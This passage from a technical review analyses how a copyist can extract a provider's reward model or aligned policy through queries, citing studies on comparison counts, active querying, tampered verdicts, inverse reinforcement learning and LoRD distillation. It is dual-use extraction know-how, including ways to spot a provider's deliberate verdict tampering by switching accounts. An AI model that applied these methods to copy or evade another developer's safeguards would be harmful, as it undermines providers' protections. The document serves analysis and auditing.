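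The simplest theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and that only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. In a language model, $\phi$ is usually the output of everything before the last layer. The information in a set of comparisons is then

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i \Delta_i^{\top}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. Zhu and colleagues prove that the typical error in the leads, on pairs like those compared, is at most

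$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest reward the assumptions allow, so the guarantee gets weaker as rewards get larger. Shah and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $d/n$ for the case where every answer is its own feature and the copyist fixes the pairs in advance.

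For evenly matched pairs and large $n$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons per feature. That is 40,000 for 100 features and 1.6 million for the 4,096 numbers that the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model might use. The second figure is probably too high, because the features of meaningful text tend to occupy a much smaller part of the space. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

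Without noise, a copyist who chooses each query based on earlier replies can do far better. Suppose the original's score is an answer's accuracy plus $w$ times its warmth, where $w$ is between 0 and 1, and the copyist can write answers with any mix of the two. Comparing an answer that is one unit warmer with one that is half a unit more accurate shows whether $w$ is above 0.5. If it is, the next pair can test 0.75, and so on. Ten queries narrow $w$ to a range of about 0.001. If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, however, each pair is closer to a coin toss than the one before, and reaching a standard error of 0.001 takes about 4 million comparisons. Making the differences in warmth and accuracy ten times larger reduces this to 40,000, because an error in $w$ then changes the difference between the two scores by ten times as much.

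Jamieson and Nowak (2011) prove a general version of the noiseless result in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*. Their model places $n$ objects at known points in a $d$-dimensional space and includes linear rewards as a special case. The number of possible rankings grows like $n^{2d}$, so any method needs at least about $2d\log_2 n$ verdicts when $n$ is large. Their algorithm goes through the objects in random order and queries only the pairs whose order the earlier verdicts don't determine. On average it needs no more than a constant multiple of $d \log n$ verdicts. In simulations with 100 objects, it never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

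The table applies these results to 10,000 answers with 100 features, which form about 50 million pairs. The first three rows follow from Jamieson and Nowak's formulas, and the last row uses the figure of 400 per feature.

| Verdicts | How the copyist picks pairs | Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | one at a time, using earlier replies | exact ranking | at least 2,000 |
| No noise | at random | even chance of the exact ranking | at least 49.6 million |
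| 20% wrong at random | one at a time, with majority votes | 95% chance of the exact ranking | at least 175,000 |
| Bradley-Terry, evenly matched | in advance | leads to within about 0.1 | 40,000 |

Random queries work better for most purposes than the second row suggests. They don't give an exact ranking because they miss close comparisons between neighbouring answers, but a copy can be useful without those. Jamieson and Nowak show that once the copyist has correctly ranked $m$ randomly chosen answers, the expected share of all pairs still misordered is on the order of $d/m^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 1,000 ranked answers and 100 features, that is around 0.01%.

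Under the Bradley-Terry model, an exact ranking is usually impractical to recover. If A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's, A is preferred only 50.25% of the time, and finding the better answer by majority vote takes about 40,000 times as many queries as it would without noise.

### Prompts that the copyist never tries

All of these counts assume that the queries cover the features that matter. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a particular kind, such as a request for help stalking a former partner. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include none of that kind is

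$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

If a kind of prompt appears once in every 10,000 random prompts, a copyist needs about 46,000 prompts to reduce the chance of missing it entirely to 1%. Even then, the copyist would learn little from a single noisy verdict. Collecting 400 such prompts at random would take about 4 million queries, whereas a copyist who knew what to look for could write 400.

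Suppose there are 100 such kinds of prompt. Ten thousand random queries would miss about 37 of them completely. A copy that was wrong about all 37 would still agree with the original on up to 99.6% of random prompts, so its errors would barely show in an ordinary fidelity test.

Safety training probably has much of its effect on rare prompts. For most everyday requests, the most helpful answer is also safe, so comparing two everyday answers reveals little about how the original weighs helpfulness against harm. The two conflict in requests that few users make. In the jailbreak tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher far more often than the one trained only on harmlessness comparisons. A copyist who samples everyday prompts collects data more like the helpfulness comparisons. This is an inference from how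 the two reward models behaved, since the study did not test copying.

More comparisons don't always make up for gaps in coverage. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however many comparisons there are. One lucky verdict can cause this kind of failure, because if a rare answer appears in only one comparison and wins, raising its score always reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, and no other data hold the score down. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract more from rewards that have less data behind them. In the same problem, the average reward lost then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

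A copyist can also use this uncertainty to choose queries. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing answers whose features differ in ways that past comparisons covered poorly. But a pair is also less informative if its result is nearly certain, like a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, to use the comparison in Shen, Sun and Ton's *Reviving The Classics* (2025). Their preferred method picks the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, using the current reward model to estimate each $p_i$. It favours pairs that differ a lot in their features but not too much in their predicted score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) contrasts this method with a rule of thumb that picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps, on the assumption that those verdicts are more reliable.

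Shen and colleagues tested the method using verdicts from open-source reward models, so their experiment was close to copying a reward model. They compared eight methods of choosing pairs, on two Anthropic datasets and with features from three language models. In each round they drew 500 prompts at random, and each method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs of answers. Choosing by Fisher information gave better rankings and better best-of-500 choices than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Comparing answers to different prompts also made every method more efficient.

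This makes better use of prompts the copyist already has, but it doesn't find new ones. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 would appear in about one in 20 of those random sets of 500. Even then, the method might pass over it, because it measures novelty with the copy's own features, and those may not distinguish the rare prompt from an ordinary one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features. For safety behaviour, an expert's list of harmful topics may help more than a clever selection rule, though a chatbot acting as judge might refuse to compare some of the answers.

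### Random errors and consistent ones

Random errors slow a copyist down more than they mislead them. Suppose a fault reverses each verdict with probability $e$, whatever the answers are. A's chance of winning changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a fraction $e$ of verdicts is reversed, the answer that used to win more often still does as long as $e$ is below 50%. But its margin over 50% is multiplied by $1-2e$, so detecting it takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many when $e$ is 20% and 25 times as many when $e$ is 40%. Jamieson and Nowak's query counts grow by the same factor.

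Reversals do more damage to the sizes of the leads. The table shows how many comparisons of one pair are needed for a standard error of 0.1, with and without 20% reversals. The last column shows the lead a copyist would eventually estimate without knowing about the reversals.

| True lead of A | B's chance of winning | Comparisons, no reversals | Comparisons, 20% reversals | Lead found by an unaware copyist |
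|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 470 | 1,400 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 12% | 950 | 5,000 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5,700 | 148,000 | 1.32 |

When A leads by 4, a copyist has to estimate the size of the lead from B's few genuine wins. Reversals add about ten false wins for each genuine one, so the estimate takes 26 times as many comparisons. A copyist who doesn't know about the reversals will also estimate that a lead of 4 is less than three times as large as a lead of 0.8, when it is five times as large.

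Consistent errors don't average out. Suppose a chatbot acting as judge favours whichever answer comes first, by the equivalent of 0.5 units of reward, and the copyist always puts A first. In the mortgage example, the estimated lead settles at 1.3 instead of 0.8, and more comparisons only make the copyist more confident in the wrong figure. Asking in both orders solves the problem, because the two estimates, 1.3 and 0.3, average to 0.8. This works less well if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same query. For any lead smaller than 0.5, the two orders then produce opposite winners, so the copyist learns that the answers are close but not which one is better.

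A preference for long answers is harder to remove, since swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which is longer. The preference may be accurate, because the original reward model may favour long answers too, or it may be a distortion caused by how the copyist worded the judging instructions. Trying several wordings would help to tell these apart, but a preference that persists across all of them could still come from using a chatbot as a judge rather than from the reward model behind it.

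Jamieson and Nowak call wrong replies "persistent errors" if they stay the same when the query is repeated, and show that no method can guarantee an exact ranking when such errors occur. As a partial remedy, they compare two objects, A and B, indirectly, through other objects that probably rank between them. If A tends to beat those objects and they tend to beat B, A probably ranks higher. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, requesting judgements on 14.5% of the pairs when they placed the signals in two dimensions and 18.5% in three. The resulting rankings disagreed with about 30% of the human judgements. The fixed map of the signals, which used all the similarity data, disagreed with 21% to 23%, so most of the disagreement came from the map or from inconsistent judgements rather than from asking fewer questions.

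Coarse grades also cause persistent errors. A mark from one to ten carries at most 3.3 bits, or one bit if the judge gives only sevens and eights. A little randomness in the judge helps separate answers that would otherwise round to the same mark. If one answer always gets a seven, and another gets a seven on 70% of runs and an eight on the rest, their averages over many runs are 7.0 and about 7.3, so the copyist can tell them apart.

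The same distinctions apply to deliberate tampering, such as the subtle alterations that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. If a provider reverses 20% of verdicts at random, the copyist needs 2.8 times as many queries to recover the order, which is a modest obstacle to anyone who can send millions. If the provider reverses the same verdicts every time, repeating a query doesn't help, but scattered reversals still partly cancel when the copyist fits one reward function to many pairs.

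Consistently altering the answers on one subject does more lasting harm to a copy. Suppose the provider reverses every verdict about medical advice, which makes up 1% of the queries. The copy learns the reversed preference as readily as any other, but its overall agreement with the original falls by only about one percentage point. The copyist could discover the alteration by sending the same queries from an account the provider doesn't suspect. The provider also risks giving bad medical judgements to honest customers it has mistaken for copyists.

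### How quickly more comparisons help

The theory above deals with simplified reward functions. In the most direct experiment on the value of extra comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) trained small reward models on the verdicts of a large one. They then measured how much the copies helped in choosing answers that the large model scored higher.

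They start with a theoretical limit. Imagine a large collection of possible answers whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and suppose each answer suits a given prompt with probability $q$. After $M$ comparisons, a policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model can gain at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

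over the average reward. The reason is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2qM$ suit the prompt, and the copyist knows nothing about the rest. Even someone who knew the exact scores of those $2qM$ answers could do no better than pick the highest, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is only about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit, by comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. When $K$ and $qM$ are large, this comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit, with or without Bradley-Terry noise.

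The proof makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, which means the copyist learns only about the answers being compared. But neural networks are useful as reward models because they generalise to other answers, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to copy Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and had another Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each. They grouped each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. Copies trained on fewer comparisons saw fewer prompts, always with 300 pairs each. The smallest training set, 600 comparisons, covered two prompts and allowed a single update of the copy's weights.

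In the noiseless version, the response that the original reward model scored higher always won. In the noisy version, the team drew each verdict once from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the verdicts. They tested the 4-billion-parameter copy only without noise.

They tested each copy by using it to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-$N$ sampling with many values of $N$ and, separately, an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights the answers by the exponential of the copy's score. For each copy, they recorded the highest average gain in the original's score at any setting.

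That peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest copy without noise, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the gain under best-of-$N$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). The $R^2$ was only 0.803 for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for a straight line in $M$.

| Verdicts | Sizes of copy | $R^2$ of the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 0.970 to 0.992 |
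| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.6B, 1.7B | 0.947 to 0.963 |

The abstract's range of 97% to 99% holds only without noise. The data also don't always distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from plain $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter copies, the two curves fit about equally well, and with noise $\log M$ fits very slightly better. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter copies, the square root fits better when the verdicts are noiseless. With noise, the difference is not significant for the 1.7-billion-parameter copy under exponential reweighting.

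Returns diminish steeply on either curve. If the square-root curve continues to hold, a 500-fold increase from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about 77% as much as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 did. Doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 would add about 9% of that earlier gain. By this measure, at least, a copyist with a few hundred thousand comparisons already has a good share of what many more could provide.

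The measure tracks only how well the copy picks high-scoring answers, which is closer to regret than to fidelity. The peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the original's scores to find the best $N$, which a copyist usually can't do. The theory suggests choosing $N$ so that the permitted divergence grows in proportion to $\log M$, because a larger allowance risks overoptimisation, a problem a 2022 study had already documented.

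Rare prompts would barely affect these results, so the smooth curve describes ordinary prompts. The 300,000 comparisons covered only 1,000 prompts. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of being absent from that training data and a 99% chance of being absent from the 128 test prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive choice of queries, human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

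### Text or probabilities

Access to a policy's probabilities should save a great many queries. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the policy gave A with probability 0.665 and B with probability 0.245. A copyist who could read those numbers would know the odds of A against B immediately, while one who could only sample answers would need about 560 samples to estimate the logarithm of those odds to within 0.1. Real answers almost never repeat, so their odds can't be estimated by counting.

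It is therefore surprising that training on a teacher's text can work better than training on its probabilities. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model to learn from a larger teacher. In every method they compared except plain imitation, the student attempts a problem and the teacher gives feedback on the attempt. When the teacher's probabilities are available, the feedback is how likely the teacher would have been to write each token. In their text-only method, the teacher writes four solutions to the problem, compares them with the student's eight attempts, and draws up a rubric of four to 12 weighted criteria. It then marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion, without seeing who wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of passes.

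With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student, the average scores on four mathematics competitions were:

| Training | What it uses from the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 15.63 |
| Imitation of written solutions | text | 17.29 |
| Matching token probabilities | probabilities | 32.82 |
| An extended version of probability matching | probabilities | 35.25 |
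| Rubrics | text, including marks | 45.87 |

The teacher averaged 56.46. On AIME 2024, one of the competitions, the rubric method reached the best score of ordinary probability matching with about 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400.

"Text-only" access here includes the teacher's solutions, its rubric and its marking, which could amount to 96 pass-or-fail judgements per problem. For a reward model, that is equivalent to access to rubric grades, and the row for imitation is a better guide to what plain text provides. Splitting the judgement into parts does seem to recover some of the detail that a single coarse grade loses. In a number theory example, a partly correct attempt scored 0.77 under the rubric and one with an invented derivation scored 0.23, while their single overall grades were 0.70 and 0.55.

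Training with only an overall grade worked nearly as well, though. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.17 to 65.02 with rubrics and to 62.50 with the overall grade. Rubrics that the teacher wrote from the problem alone, without looking at any solution, reached 60.79. So most of the improvement came from having a strong model as a judge. Rubrics based on only one of the teacher's solutions did much worse, at 47.08, perhaps because they penalised valid methods that the teacher did not use.

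Hong and colleagues also compared rubric rewards with the probabilities the teacher assigned to a fixed set of attempts. They measured how often each signal scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Rubric rewards reached 0.90. The teacher's probabilities reached only 0.35, so the teacher tended to assign higher probabilities to incorrect attempts than to correct ones.

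That result is weaker evidence about copying a reward model than it looks, because the experiment rewarded the student for solving mathematics problems correctly, whether or not it behaved like the teacher. As training went on, the rubric-trained student got better at mathematics while its choice of words became less like the teacher's. Matching probabilities may still give the more faithful copy. Preferences have no correct answers against which to compare the two signals, and the gains outside mathematics were small. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the student improved by 1.6 points on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

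## Recovering a hidden reward from an aligned model's behaviour

Training on a reward model changes how often a policy gives each answer, so the answers contain indirect evidence about the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, reversing the usual process of finding behaviour that earns a given reward. Roboticists have long used it to infer what a demonstrator is trying to do. Someone who applies it to a language model needs only answers and something to compare them with, not scores or verdicts from the reward model.

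### Turning answers into preferences

The copyist usually compares the trained policy with the reference model. They send the same prompt to both, label the policy's answer as preferred and the reference model's as rejected, and fit a reward model to many such pairs.

These labels are crude, because the trained policy sometimes gives bad answers and the reference model sometimes gives good ones, but the copyist can still recover reward differences from them. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ was 1. The reference model gave each answer a third of the time, while the trained policy gave A 66.5% of the time and C 9.0%. In 22.2% of pairs, A comes from the policy and C from the reference model, so A is labelled as preferred. In 3.0% of pairs, the reverse happens and C is labelled as preferred. The odds in favour of A are therefore 7.4 to 1, which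 is $e^2$, so a copyist who fits the Bradley-Terry loss to enough of these pairs recovers A's lead of 2 over C.

The result is the same as the log ratio between the two models, with the same unknown constant for each prompt. But the copyist no longer needs either model's probabilities, and the fitted reward model is a separate network that can score any text.

### A test with one value

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on policies whose reward they knew, so that they could check the result. The original reward model was a classifier that scored text only for toxicity (abusive or offensive language) and gave higher rewards to less toxic text. The policies were two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

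To recover it, they took the list of numbers $h(o)$ that the base model computes from an output $o$, and fitted one linear layer on top:

$$\hat R(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$$

Only $w$ and $b$ change during fitting, so the method can find only a reward that the base model's existing features already express. If $x$ is the lead of the preferred output over the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\; -2x)$$

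The first term applies when the pair is in the right order and the second when it isn't.

Joselowitz and colleagues call this a max-margin method because it pushes the rewards of the two kinds of output as far apart as it can. The loss weights a pair twice as heavily when its order is wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss levels off towards zero as the preferred output's lead grows, but this loss keeps falling at the same rate, so something else has to limit the size of the rewards, such as a cap on $w$ or stopping training. The method can therefore find which outputs score higher, but the data don't determine by how much.

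The first test was a toy case in which a 70M model completed sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]". Before reward training, 151 of its 500 completions used a toxic adjective, and afterwards none did. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic examples with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, which works out to an accuracy of about 80%.

The recovered reward had a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.40 with the original, but even perfectly separating toxic from non-toxic adjectives would give only about 0.50. The original reward was about +0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus a random amount of up to 0.2 either way, so the order within each group was random. The toy case therefore can't show whether the method recovers a finer ranking.

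Adding toxic examples to a set that had none raised precision from 0.64 to 0.74, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones lowered both precision and rank correlation. The non-toxic examples come from the trained policy, so querying that policy more may help less than finding more varied examples of what its training discouraged.

The main experiments used 2,000 public comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, half of them toxic, with 500 held back for testing. The recovered rewards classified 84.15% of comments correctly for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model, slightly better than the original.

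Those figures measure label accuracy. Fidelity, reported in an appendix, was much lower. The 410M copy agreed with the original on 72.0% of the test comments. The team also recovered a reward from a 70M policy whose training had failed. That reward classified every test comment as non-toxic, yet it agreed with the original on 64.2% of them because the original classified most comments as non-toxic. The 410M copy's agreement was therefore only about eight points higher than that of a scorer that never detects toxicity.

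Part of the disagreement may be harmless, because a copy could rank every comment as the original does and still classify many of them differently. Both models classify a comment by whether its score is above or below zero, and comparisons don't determine where zero should be. The original classified about 36% of the comments as toxic, and the 410M copy about 61%. A rank correlation between the two models' scores on these comments wouldn't depend on where zero is.

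Two other things make the headline accuracy hard to interpret. The paper reports 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy on the test comments, but the error rates in its appendix imply 74.6% and 84.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It is also unclear how much the recovered rewards depend on the two models' behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues describe their training pairs in one place as outputs of the two models, and in another as toxic and non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, which is the size of the Jigsaw training set. If labelled comments were used instead of the models' outputs, the rewards were fitted to human labels as well as to behaviour. That would help explain how a copy could be slightly more accurate than the original while agreeing with it so little.

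The recovered rewards were also more sensitive to wording than the original. Rephrasing a neutral notice about deleting a Wikipedia page barely moved the original's score, from 5.21 to 5.28. The 70M copy's score fell from 14.29 to 6.62, a drop of about three quarters of the average gap between its scores for non-toxic and toxic comments. The 410M copy's score fell from 18.28 to 7.75. Both copies still scored the notice as non-toxic, so a test of classification accuracy would miss the change.

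### Training on the recovered rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new policies on both good and poor recovered rewards. The poor ones had been recovered from policies whose own training had barely reduced toxicity. The table gives the probability of toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of test prompts, averaged over 15 runs for the trained policies.

| Policy | 70M | 410M |
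|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the original | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on a good recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Trained on a poor recovered reward | 16.51% | 23.60% |

The 70M results are good evidence that a recovered reward can replace the original in training for a single value. The difference between 6.71% and 6.15% is within the variation between runs, whereas the poor reward left the policy more toxic than before. The 410M results are less informative because even the original lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points, with a spread of about 1.2 points between runs. A copy could therefore have little effect and still come close to the original.

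The noise tests are weaker evidence. The team added random noise to the finished reward models and measured how well they still classified comments. The 70M reward kept its accuracy up to a noise level of 0.005 and lost some at 0.01, while the 410M reward kept its accuracy at every level tested. But the poor rewards were stable too, because their scores were so large (around 410 for the 70M model) that the noise made no difference. The tests also didn't add noise to the answers used to fit the reward, which is where a copyist would face it.

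### Is it useful to recover many rewards?

Joselowitz and colleagues ran the fitting for 60 passes through training and treated the result of each pass as a separate reward model. For the 70M model, eight of these reward models performed about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but they assigned rewards in different patterns. Some penalised toxic comments heavily, while others gave non-toxic comments large rewards. Seven of the poor reward models also differed in their patterns, though all seven had an F1 score of 0.69.

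The team sees this variety of rewards as a strength. They think it reflects how human preferences vary and lets a developer choose the reward that suits the task or combine several.

The claim seems right about one use of the eight rewards but wrong about why they differ. An auditor who wants to know what a policy's training encouraged should prefer eight plausible rewards to one, because a conclusion that holds under all eight is safer. But all eight come from one run on one set of data, so differences between people's preferences can't explain the variation. The rewards can differ because the loss doesn't fix how far one output must outscore another, and each pass stopped at a different point. They could also share a mistake, which averaging would not remove.

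Someone copying a reward model is trying to match one original, so if two candidate copies differ in a way that affects training, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose one recovered reward scores a polite answer 10, a mildly rude one 8 and an abusive one 0, while another scores them 10, 2 and 0. Both separate polite from abusive text perfectly. With $\beta$ at 5 and a reference model that gives the polite and mildly rude answers equally often, the best policy would give the polite answer about 1.5 times as often as the mildly rude one under the first reward, and about 5 times as often under the second. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest limiting the range of the rewards as a remedy, but that wouldn't help here because both already run from 0 to 10.

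### A larger test, with general-purpose rewards

The frequencies in the pairs can settle some of this, if the loss uses them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a loss that does. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and $K$ from the reference model, and train a network to pick out the policy's answer. The network gives each answer a score $R$, and the predicted chance that answer $i$ is the policy's is

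$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given answer in the set came from the policy is proportional to the policy's probability of giving it divided by the reference model's. Under the formula for the best policy, this ratio is $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the constant cancels. The best scores are therefore the original's rewards divided by $\beta$, plus an unknown constant. With $K = 1$, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from the three-answer example.

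They tested the method on five existing reward models. For each, they trained Llama-2-7B on the original reward, recovered a reward from its answers before and after training, and compared the two rewards. They then trained a second policy from the same starting point, using the recovered reward, and had GPT-4 choose between the two policies' answers. A 50% win rate would mean that GPT-4 had no preference.

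| Original | Spearman rank correlation | Pairwise agreement | Reward lost by the new policy | New policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 0.26 | 45.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, the correlation is at least 0.89 in every configuration, but in the results only Ultra-RM reaches that. The recovered rewards still match the originals much more closely than the toxicity copy matched its own, and on harder material. They put about one pair in seven in the wrong order, but the new policies lose little reward.

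The loss may be small partly because the errors are mostly among mediocre answers. Beigi and colleagues report that the top tenth of answers under the recovered reward overlapped with the original's top tenth by 89% to 93%. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal with the Pearson correlation they found for Ultra-RM (0.91), the overlap would be only about 70%. The recovered rewards may be unusually accurate for the best answers, but the reported overlap is worth checking independently.

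The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. Enlarging the reward network beyond 98 million parameters didn't help either, and replacing Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B as the source of text features changed almost nothing. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the limit comes from how much information the contrast between the two models contains. PPO only approximates the best policy, so the policy's behaviour may not reflect some of the original reward model's preferences.

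Beigi and colleagues had the exact model from which the first policy was trained, and used it both for the comparisons and to train the new policy. Someone copying a closed chatbot would normally have only a substitute for that model, and using it would distort the recovered reward.

Copying only the policy doesn't require a separate reward model. The team compared three ways to get from the starting model to the trained policy and scored the results with the original reward model.

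| Policy | Average reward | Win rate against the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained policy's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Training on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation on the same answers | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained policy | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov and colleagues), applied with the trained policy's answers marked as preferred to the starting model's, recovered nearly all the gain. Plain imitation, which uses only the policy's answers, recovered about two thirds. So most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast with the starting model, whether or not the copyist turns that contrast into an explicit reward.

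Beigi and colleagues wanted an explicit reward because it is easier to inspect. They broke its scores down into thousands of features and looked for those unusually active in answers that exploit flaws in the original reward. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. An auditor can use a list like this to see what training encouraged, which a copied policy doesn't show directly.

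### Copying the policy without a reward

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, also copy an aligned model without recovering a reward. Their method, LoRD, doesn't need the reference model. It builds preferences from the copy's own answers, in the following steps:

1. The copyist records the original's answer to each prompt.
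2. The copy writes two answers of its own.
3. After some training, the copyist checks how the copy's probability of giving each answer has changed. The answer whose probability has risen more counts as preferred.
4. Further training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It also does this for the original's recorded answer, within a limit.

Training the copy towards the original's answer should also raise the probability of similar answers. If the original recommends a train, and the copy's two attempts recommend a train and a flight, the probability of the first attempt should rise more. The original's recorded answer stays in the loss because otherwise the copy would only reinforce its own tendencies. When neither attempt's probability has risen enough, which is common early on, the recorded answer replaces the preferred attempt. The copyist queries the original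 once per prompt and can reuse the reply in every round.

In most of their tests, Liang and colleagues copied GPT-3.5-turbo into Llama3-8B with fewer than 100 queries. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 82.8% and Llama3-8B scored 62.2% before the copying. With 64 queries, imitation raised Llama3-8B's score to 76.0% and LoRD raised it to 78.5%. LoRD also levelled off with about 87% fewer queries than imitation.

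They also asked the original to choose between the copy's two answers, which is closer to the grading that Anthropic alleges. On German-to-English translation, this method scored 20 to 23 on BLEU-4 (a measure of overlap with a reference translation), compared with 27 for LoRD. GPT-3.5-turbo also picked the first answer only 84 times in 255, although the order was random. Liang and colleagues think the main problem is that the copy never sees a good translation when the original only chooses the better of two poor ones. Hong and colleagues got large gains from a judge's overall grades, but they used stronger judges and worked on mathematics, so the value of a judge's verdicts probably depends on both the judge and the task.

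Liang and colleagues also claim that imitation, probability matching and LoRD all reproduce the original's distribution of answers given enough data. This is plausible for imitation on the prompts the copyist covers, if the copy is large enough. Their formal statement is weaker than it seems, because it assumes that the training loss falls to zero. The imitation loss can reach zero only if the original always gives the same answer to a prompt. LoRD's loss can approach zero once the preferred answers are far more likely than the rejected ones, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong.

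To measure safety, the team used prompts from two datasets, DiaSafety and SafeRLHF, and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automated service that rates text for toxicity and similar qualities. Lower scores are better.

| Model | DiaSafety, toxicity | SafeRLHF, toxicity | SafeRLHF, profanity | SafeRLHF, severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B before copying | 14.20 | 7.92 | 2.80 | 0.30 |
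| After imitation | 8.31 | 4.87 | 1.66 | 0.16 |
| After LoRD | 6.45 | 3.55 | 2.84 | 0.38 |

The paper prints the first figure as 1420, evidently missing its decimal point. LoRD beat imitation on all five DiaSafety scores and on three of the five SafeRLHF scores. On the other two, profanity and severe toxicity, it did worse than imitation and slightly worse than the model before copying.

These results show that the copies became less toxic, but not whether they became more like the original, because Liang and colleagues give no scores for GPT-3.5-turbo. If that model scored 8 on DiaSafety, the imitation copy would be the more faithful one. Toxicity scores also mainly measure offensive language, so a polite guide to stealing someone's identity would score low, as would an evasive answer to a harmless question. They don't measure whether the copy refuses the same requests as the original, how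 it weighs helpfulness against harm, or whether it is honest. Studies of the safety of distilled students test some of these directly.

### Why a language model's probabilities make a poor reward model

Someone with a good copy of the policy could try to use the log ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's as the reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often works badly. It compares an explicit reward model, which has a separate output for the score, with an implicit one, whose score is the log ratio. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss.

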